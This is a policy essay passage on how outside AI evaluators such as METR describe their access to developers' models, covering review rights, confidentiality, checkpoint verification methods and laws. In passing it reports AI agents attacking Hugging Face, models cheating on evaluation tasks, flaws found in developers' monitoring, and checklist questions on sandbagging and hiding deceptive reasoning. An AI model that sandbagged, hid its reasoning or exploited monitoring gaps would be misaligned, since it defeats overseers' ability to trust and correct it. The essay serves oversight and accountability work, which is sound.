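The effect of these rights depends on the grounds for using them. If a developer may only correct errors and protect secrets, an evaluator can still report that it had three days and found something alarming, but a developer that can withhold approval for any reason can block the finding too. In practice, protecting secrets is hard to separate from blocking a finding, because the finding may rest on confidential evidence. A developer that removes only secrets, in good faith, can still leave the finding without support.

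### METR's report on GPT-5

METR said in a "note on independence" in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some details and wording of its "assurance checklist" (the questions it put to OpenAI), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

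But two of those redactions concern METR's access and its dealings with OpenAI. The checklist covers what OpenAI told METR, and OpenAI received the interim report six days before releasing GPT-5. The missing context might have helped readers judge what OpenAI knew before the launch. The review could leave METR's conclusions unchanged while removing detail about how METR reached them.

Evaluators sometimes leave out details for reasons unrelated to their contracts. In the same discussion, Sato agreed that METR should have specified that it tested the "thinking" version of GPT-5. OpenAI's system card was clearer about which version METR had tested.

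METR used the same note in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote explaining the arrangement. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review the reports to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve their safety conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

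So the contract gave OpenAI the broader power, and only the informal understanding limited it. METR reports no problem with how OpenAI behaved, but OpenAI had little reason to go beyond the understanding, because METR's main conclusions about all three models were fairly reassuring. A report that a model was too dangerous to release would have been a much harder test of the understanding.

According to the footnote, METR could also freely publish any part of its work that depended only on access that had since become public. Once a model is on sale, anyone can query it, so METR could publish scores that others could reproduce. This freedom covers much less of an access statement, because when METR received a checkpoint and what OpenAI told it about that checkpoint stay private after the release. Under this wording, OpenAI seems to have had more legal control over METR's description of its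 access than over many of METR's test results.

Even with that control, OpenAI approved the dated log in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. METR sent a draft on 14 November and published on 19 November, so the review took at most five days. The GPT-5.6 Sol report has a nearly identical note but no dates. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI objected to them or METR left them out on its own.

### How METR's terms changed

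METR's later agreements did not all move in the same direction.

| METR's work | Companies' rights over the public text | Changes METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review and approval | Three kinds of redaction, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Review and approval | None to conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of their own non-public information, but no approval | Minor edits, and the loss of some supporting details |
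| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval | None to conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work | Redactions, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

The last of these produced one of the fullest access statements so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI agreed at the start that the three investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general.

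The investigators used that freedom to disclose that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which the company had asked them to add. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

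The evaluators also showed where OpenAI had limited the evidence. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. They paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from an agent.

OpenAI's comments seem to have affected the tone of this report more than that of METR's earlier ones. METR had said that OpenAI's review had not changed the tone of its model reports, but Wijk and colleagues edited theirs for emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. Some of those edits may have made the report fairer or more accurate, and the investigators stand by their substantive claims. But the public can't compare the draft with the final version, so readers can't tell whether the edits softened the findings, which can happen even when an evaluator is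 very open about its access.

METR has found a partial remedy for this elsewhere. METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences between them. If evaluators also published their drafts from before and after a developer's comments, with secrets removed from both, readers could judge the effect of the comments.

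The limits of the Hugging Face investigation soon drew political attention. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the concern that the company "may have limited an independent audit of the incident". The letter cites press reporting, but the investigators had already disclosed many of the limits themselves, so people could question them without a leak.

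### Depending on the developer for the next model

If an evaluator doesn't report how long it had access, or criticises the length only mildly, it is hard to tell why. It may have had nothing to complain about, or its contract may have stopped it from saying more. It may also have held back to protect its relationship with the developer, whose permission it needs if it hopes to test the next model.

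METR is unusually frank about its need for good working relationships with companies. In its Frontier Risk Report, it says this need affected the design of the exercise, including the option to leave silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Wijk and colleagues had a different concern, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. An evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again could still have that worry, and it would affect the text in much the same way.

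Money seems to matter less, at least for METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use free computing from the companies, and the Hugging Face investigators alone used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. METR could have paid for that many times over from the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised in the six months to August 2026, but only the developer could have given it access to an unreleased model.

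There is some evidence that criticizing a developer doesn't end an evaluator's access. In March 2026 METR published the flaws it had found in Anthropic's monitoring. It later evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and published further reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. In OpenAI's case, the Hugging Face report came out in August, and METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood, also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI then included METR in its November agreements.

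These cases show that an evaluator can publish serious faults and keep working with the company, but they are weaker evidence that it can publish whatever it finds. OpenAI may have agreed to the October test before it saw the August report. Developers also have a reason to welcome criticism of their monitoring, because it helps them to learn about the holes. They might react differently to an evaluator who said they had misled the public. METR is well funded and well known, which makes it harder for a developer to drop, and a smaller evaluator might not get the same treatment.

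The clearest evidence that evaluators are not free to speak would be a case of one losing access after criticising a developer, but such a case could easily stay hidden under confidentiality rules like METR's. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover METR's relationships with developers as well as its access to their models. Only the researchers on a project know which unreleased model they are testing and when. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows what it is. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

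METR warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. The rule makes sense, because if staff denied having access whenever they had none, a refusal to comment would reveal that they had it. But an employee who followed the rule could not tell a journalist that a developer had stopped inviting METR, so outsiders could not distinguish a broken relationship from a secret evaluation.

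In May 2024, Stein-Perlman had to guess from public information whether METR had had recent special access, and guessed that it hadn't. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* fits that guess because it has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. But the list includes only public reports, so it doesn't rule out private work.

### What each side has reason to keep private

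Developers have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property. If they couldn't, they would probably share less with evaluators. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal model. Its limit on raw reasoning is also easier to understand because competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models.

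Security is another reason. A detailed account of how a model got past a company's defences could help someone repeat the attack, and a full record of a test on pathogens could contain the instructions the developer is trying to keep from the public. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

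The reasons for keeping an evaluator's findings confidential apply much less to a statement of its access. Knowing how many days an evaluator had, or whether it could read the model's reasoning, is of little use to an attacker. Before release, the dates could reveal that a new model exists and roughly when it will be ready, but this concern largely ends once the model is released. A contract could therefore let the evaluator publish its access conditions only after release. That wouldn't help with models the developer never releases, whose existence may remain secret.

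An evaluator may describe its tests vaguely, even when the developer would let it say more, to keep the test questions out of models' training data. If the questions leak, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and the test stops measuring its ability.

The same concern can limit what an evaluator does with its access. In November 2025, METR had access to a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that showed its reasoning, but "without zero data retention", so OpenAI had not ruled out keeping what METR sent to it. METR doesn't say whether this was why it examined so few transcripts with visible reasoning, but an evaluator with unpublished tasks would have been wise not to run them on that version. None of the ten items covers data retention. It would be worth adding, because a reader who knows only that METR could see the model's reasoning may assume that it could do so safely on any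 test.

### The firings at OpenAI

Employees who deal with evaluators are also bound by confidentiality, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how unclear the limits can be. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (1 October 2026), Sinkewicz relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three safety staff whom it accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

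The three researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Only Korbak's dismissal has a publicly stated connection to METR.

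OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two sides haven't released enough information for the public to settle this. OpenAI hasn't specified what information it thinks the researchers shared, and it could hardly publish the details if they really are sensitive. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR may still tell it something he had no permission to share, and a company can enforce a rule that its staff had understood differently.

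In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a press leak. They argue that the firings are "chilling the open culture" at the company because colleagues can no longer tell which conduct is safe.

If they are right, access statements could become less accurate even if evaluators' contracts stayed the same. Evaluators often rely on a developer's staff to learn what they have been given. Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI's researchers how the company had put together the data they were using. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and they later received 1,196 chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the shared message board. If staff had been too nervous to explain how the transcripts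 were chosen, the investigators might have described the first set as more complete than it was.

So far, the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the researchers themselves, who have an obvious interest in the dispute. METR's October report and OpenAI's November agreements show that official cooperation continued after the firings, but they don't show whether individual employees now speak less freely. OpenAI's list of approved employees limits what Apollo can learn, though it may also reassure those employees that they won't lose their jobs for answering Apollo's questions.

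## Can an evaluator know which model it was given?

An evaluator knows first-hand when its access began and ended, but it usually learns from the developer which model it had. Before a release, evaluators generally reach the model over the internet. They send a request to a named service, and the developer's servers route it to a model and return text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes most outside testing as confined to this kind of access. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the text doesn't identify the model that produced it. If the developer switched the service to a different checkpoint overnight, the evaluator might or might not notice a jump in its scores.

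METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists "the final checkpoint" among the things OpenAI provided. METR knew it had a service with that label, but the word "final" almost certainly came from OpenAI. The label may well have been right, but METR would have seen the same one if an engineer had connected the wrong file by mistake.

To say which model it tested, an evaluator has to establish which checkpoint answered its requests, whether the developer released that same checkpoint, and whether the public version had the same safeguards and settings. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints with biological content filters turned off. The public version had those filters on, so it would have differed from what SecureBio tested even if OpenAI had released one of those checkpoints unchanged.

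An evaluator can't settle much by asking a model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models what they were. The models could name their family and developer, but they gave reliable technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A one-line hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama made their answers about their identity much less accurate.

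### Comparing two services by their answers

Researchers have developed statistical tests for customers who suspect that a company selling access to a model has substituted a cheaper one. An evaluator could use the same tests to check whether the developer released the checkpoint that the evaluator had tested. The evaluator would save a sample of answers during its access, give the public model the same prompts after launch, and test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

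*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one such test. The researchers asked each service to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about 10 answers to each. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both had the same token. If the services run the same model, two answers from different services should match at about as many positions as two answers from one service.

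Suppose that two answers from the same service match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different services match at 9. The distance between the services is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if the services were identical. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two services many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ. At that threshold, the tester will wrongly conclude that identical services differ in about one in 20 comparisons.

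The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of open models in a median of 77.4% of trials. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. The fine-tuning result is the closest to the evaluator's problem, because a developer that changes a checkpoint before release will often have trained it a little further. But the fine-tuned model had only 8 billion parameters, and the rate may be different for a frontier model.

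Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per test. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A company can change a model's answers by compressing it to save money or by making a software mistake, so a difference doesn't prove that the company was cheating.

A newer test is cheaper and covers current models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that a model asked to pick a random number, letter or colour gives some answers more often than others. They ask a service five such questions 50 times each, then compare how often it gives each answer with the frequencies in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model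 for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Those pairs were different products, though. Even the most closely related, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, probably differ far more than two checkpoints saved a week apart. The method could still help an evaluator with several checkpoints, who could store a set of answers from each and, after the launch, calculate which set best matched the public model. Miao and colleagues do this with different models in simulated audits and report high accuracy.

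A developer that wanted to deceive an evaluator could defeat some of these tests. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent only a fifth of its requests to a compressed model, the test based on matching tokens did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every request went to the compressed model, which is much worse than Gao and colleagues found with a similar set-up. The test's power evidently depends on details that an evaluator would have to check for itself.

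A developer also knows which account belongs to the evaluator and could serve that account a different model throughout. The comparison after launch would have a good chance of exposing this, but only if the evaluator bought its public access under an ordinary customer's name. Otherwise the developer could serve the evaluator the tested checkpoint again.

An honest developer can still fail the comparison, because the tests examine a model's behaviour, which depends on its settings as well as its weights. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting could make their test reject a service that was still running the right model. An evaluator therefore needs the same system prompt, reasoning effort and sampling settings both times. Published reports rarely give enough detail for anyone else to match these settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000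 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Public models also change after launch. Some services report the probabilities behind each word, and researchers can track these over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows one change in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025, and one in the GPT-4o service on Microsoft's Azure between June and December. In another service, the words changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflected a superficial change in how the software splits up text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that uses only the first token of each answer. It aims to detect further training, compression or a new system prompt, but doesn't distinguish between them. An evaluator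 that waits three months to compare the public model with the one it tested might find a difference introduced after launch, so it should make the comparison on launch day or soon after.

An evaluator can't make this comparison for a helpful-only model, because the developer offers no public version of it. METR could in principle have checked whether its ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol matched the one on sale, but it would still have relied on OpenAI's claim that the "railfree" version came from the same model. The same problem arises with models that a developer uses only internally.

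Stricter statistical tests exist, but evaluators usually can't run them. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that checks how highly a trusted local copy of the model ranks each word the service returns. This requires the model's weights, and an evaluator that had them would have little need to check which model it was given.

### What a hash of the weights proves

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same code or reconstruct a file from its code. A developer could therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing anything useful about them.

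Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to a checkpoint on 2 March and publishes a hash of its weights. On 20 March the developer releases the model and publishes a hash of the released weights. If the two hashes match, the files are identical. If they don't, the files differ, but the hashes can't show by how much. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different hash, and so would extensive further training or compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, even if compression hardly changed its answers.

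Matching hashes would not show that the evaluator tested that file, or that the public service runs the file whose hash the developer published at launch. The developer could have published 7c1e on 2 March while its servers ran something else, and the evaluator, which saw only text, could not have told the difference. The hashes also do not cover the filters or the system prompt, which are not part of the weights. The developer could hash the weights, filters and system prompt together, but then any small change to a filter would change the hash.

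The hash is still useful because it commits the developer to a specific claim. If a regulator, a court or an embedded evaluator later examined the stored checkpoint, it could compute the hash and compare it with the one from March, which would reveal whether the developer had substituted another file. Without a hash, the developer could choose whichever file was most convenient and say that it was "the final checkpoint".

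Somebody still has to confirm which file was running during the test. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run its own programs on the developer's system without copying the weights. An evaluator with that access could compute the hash itself. It would still have to trust that the file it hashed was the one used to answer its requests, but deceiving it about this would take the developer much more effort than mislabelling a service.

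### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some processors can confirm which file is running. They contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The chip can sign a record of the software it loaded with a key that nobody can extract.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses such an area to test a model:

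1. The developer and the evaluator check the chip's signature, to make sure that the sealed area is genuine and runs the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads its encrypted test.
3. The sealed area computes the hashes of both, runs the test, and produces a score.
4. The chip signs a record that ties the score to those hashes, and the record goes into a public log.
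5. After release, the public version also runs in a sealed area, which refuses to start if the model's hash doesn't match the log.

With the last step in place, a customer could confirm that the model answering a question was the one that got the score. The evaluator's test questions would also stay secret from the developer, which would remove the worry about data retention raised by METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

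Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and ran only a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On ordinary processors, it produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an uncompressed version on a graphics processor outside the sealed area produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (Their own figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the cost of the sealed area.) At the prototype's speed, generating the 32 million tokens that METR allowed for one attempt at a task would take about 200 days.

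Newer graphics processors also have sealed areas, and with these the slowdown is much smaller. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia H100. The protection reduced the number of tokens per second by just under 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with one request at a time. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a frontier model, which is far too large for one processor. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection didn't yet extend across several graphics processors.

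With the sealed area, readers have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer about which file ran, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which to trust. But then a successful attack on any one of the chips could leak the weights or the test questions.

A more basic limitation for evaluators is that the prototype releases only a single overall score. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which it could detect only by examining the attempts. A signed score from a sealed area could have badly misled readers despite being provably genuine. An evaluator would also need the full transcripts, and the system would need to release them without exposing the developer's secrets.

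Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer would publish a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, and attach a mathematical proof to each answer. Anyone could then check that the committed model had produced the answer, without seeing the weights. But creating the proofs takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. Researchers have since built systems for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the computing needed for large ones as substantial in 2025, and Schnabl and colleagues called the approach orders of magnitude slower than theirs. An evaluation that uses millions of tokens would take far more computing to prove than a single MobileNet prediction.

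All of these methods except the statistical tests need the developer's cooperation. A developer that ran both its evaluations and its public service in sealed hardware would give up the freedom to change the model quietly after a test. Developers may reasonably want to keep some of that freedom, for example to fix a dangerous flaw within hours.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR has so far relied mainly on written answers. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI had to say whether the statements in an "assurance checklist" were true. The statements were about things METR could not observe, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results.

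METR also gave Anthropic a similar checklist, which is public in full. It appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and contains ten main assumptions. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Among other things, METR wanted to know whether:

- anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability
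- the model's visible reasoning was the original text and not a summary
- the developer had penalised the model for reasoning about deception, which could teach it to hide such thoughts
- earlier checkpoints had ever deliberately underperformed
- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance the developer had seen internally.

None of the ten identifies the checkpoint by a hash or even a date, or states that it is the one the public will use. The question about matching the best internal performance partly addresses this, since a developer that had given METR a noticeably weaker version could not honestly have said yes. But a checkpoint could be just as capable as the released model and still behave quite differently when someone asks it for help with a crime. One more line asking the developer to name the checkpoint, and later confirm whether it was the one released, would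 provide the missing information with almost no extra effort.

METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview could reveal a careless error in the answers about that person's work, but it is very weak protection against a deliberate lie.

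Asking for more detail worked better. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. So a developer can give a wrong answer in good faith and correct it after a follow-up question. But this correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again and admit the mistake. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model.

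Written answers can cover facts that no hash or chip could establish. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared every technique and internal tool it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance. No technical proof can show that a company isn't withholding a better tool. Secure hardware could prove that METR tested a particular file, but not whether the developer had trained the model to hide its abilities.

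The written answer about the model's identity is a substitute for better evidence. A named executive's signature would give it more weight, because a false statement could then be traced to a person, and several employees would probably know it was false. That should deter most lies about which checkpoint a company released. It would do much less to prevent mistakes, since the executive is unlikely to have checked which file the servers were running. A published hash and a comparison on launch day would catch some of those mistakes cheaply and without new hardware.

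Until developers offer a better way to confirm which model was tested, evaluators can at least state the source of each claim about the model. "We tested the final checkpoint" and "OpenAI told us that this was the final checkpoint, and we did not check" may describe the same access, but only the second shows that the claim relies on OpenAI's word.

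## Does any law require these statements?

A law could require evaluators to publish their access conditions, whatever their contracts said. The European Union and three US states have passed rules that address outside testing, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Nearly all of these rules make the developer responsible for disclosure.

| Rule | Who must disclose, and to whom | What it covers about outsiders | Maximum penalty |
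|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | External evaluators' access and resources | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Large developer to the public | The extent of evaluators' involvement | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer to the public | Probably much the same as California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
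| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developer to the public | As in California, plus an auditor's report from 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House accord | Companies to announce a roadmap for safety controls, but no disclosure about outside auditing or testing among the published deadlines | Hiring an external auditor | None |

### The EU's rules

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model and document its attempts to make the model misbehave, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator.

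That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice, which the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page presents as a way to show compliance with Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the independent external evaluation the code requires if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

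Under the code, evaluators should have adequate access, information, time and computing power. Adequate access depends on the test and can include access to the model's internal activity or a helpful-only version. The paper that sets out access levels AL1 to AL3 maps them to the code. For most tests, the code gives 20 working days as a guide to adequate time. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only six weekdays, but that doesn't establish a breach, because the 20-day figure is only a guide and another evaluator may have had longer.

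What counts as adequate may also change. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". If embedded assessments become common, a week of black-box access will be harder to defend as adequate.

The developer must send the AI Office a model report before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. The developer can either describe in the report the access and resources it gave external evaluators or arrange for the evaluators to send the AI Office this information themselves. The second option comes close to an access statement, but the developer decides whether to use it, and the public doesn't see what the evaluators send.

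The code requires developers to publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can be high-level and leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore tell the AI Office that an evaluator had four days with an early checkpoint, but tell the public only that outside experts took part.

The Act sets the fines in the table and also allows them for giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request. When the code came out in July 2025, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported that the rules would become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. An evaluator's public account could give the AI Office a reason to question a developer's report that it might otherwise have accepted.

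### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, so it does not cover capable models trained with less. Its rules on outside testing apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't define "extent". A court might decide that it includes the length and depth of access, but a developer could argue that "two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks" was enough. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators.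 The developer must publish its approach to using them, but that approach could be to use very few.

The duty to report starts when a developer makes a model available to others for use, which would probably include a public preview like Google's first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This trigger is close to the definition of deployment PauseAI wanted. But the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a developer might argue that its preview was a test. For models used only inside the company, the developer sends risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

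SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A false claim about outside testing could violate this ban if the testing concerned such a risk and the error was material. A developer that made the claim honestly, and had reasonable grounds for it at the time, is exempt.

California's attorney general enforces the law. According to a legislative committee analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large. Damage to its reputation would probably worry the company more.

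Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original information for five years, so an investigator could later compare the withheld information with an evaluator's public statements.

SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns, but it does little for evaluators. A developer can't forbid a covered employee to tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the company had lied about an outside test could use this protection. But the listed recipients don't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the protection would not obviously cover an employee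 who took the same concern to METR. According to the committee analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protections, so an evaluator working under contract can't rely on them to escape a confidentiality clause.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but its concern is plausible for claims about testing, because the attorney general would rarely know a claim was wrong unless someone involved said so.

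### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the New York, California and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits. New York's transparency reports therefore probably have to cover outside evaluators in the same general way as California's. The maximum penalty is higher for repeat violations, at $3 million, but the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

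New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

Illinois kept an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, under which a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report its methodology, the nature of the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings.

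This is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring an access statement. The auditor must tell readers what kind of information it saw, but does not have to say how much time it had or what the developer refused to provide. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

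Unlike the tests described so far, the audit covers whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, and the auditor does not have to test a model. An evaluator that spent three days testing a new model for the same developer would have no duty to publish anything.

The audit could still expose a false account of that evaluator's work. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires the developer to summarise evaluators' involvement and bans misleading statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, which could include the evaluator's contract and records of its access dates. The developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises, but neither restriction would stop the auditor from noticing that the developer had reported three days of access as three weeks.

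### The federal government and the accord

A federal law could override the state laws, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse after earlier attempts to pre-empt state AI rules. One draft, the Great American AI Act, would require regular audits by federally licensed organisations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the draft as stronger than the Illinois law because auditors would also judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

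Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the benchmarking used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" may be classified under a presidential order from June. The list of trusted partners who get early access to the most powerful models was also not public. If those partners include evaluators, classification might stop them from describing their access even if the developer did not object.

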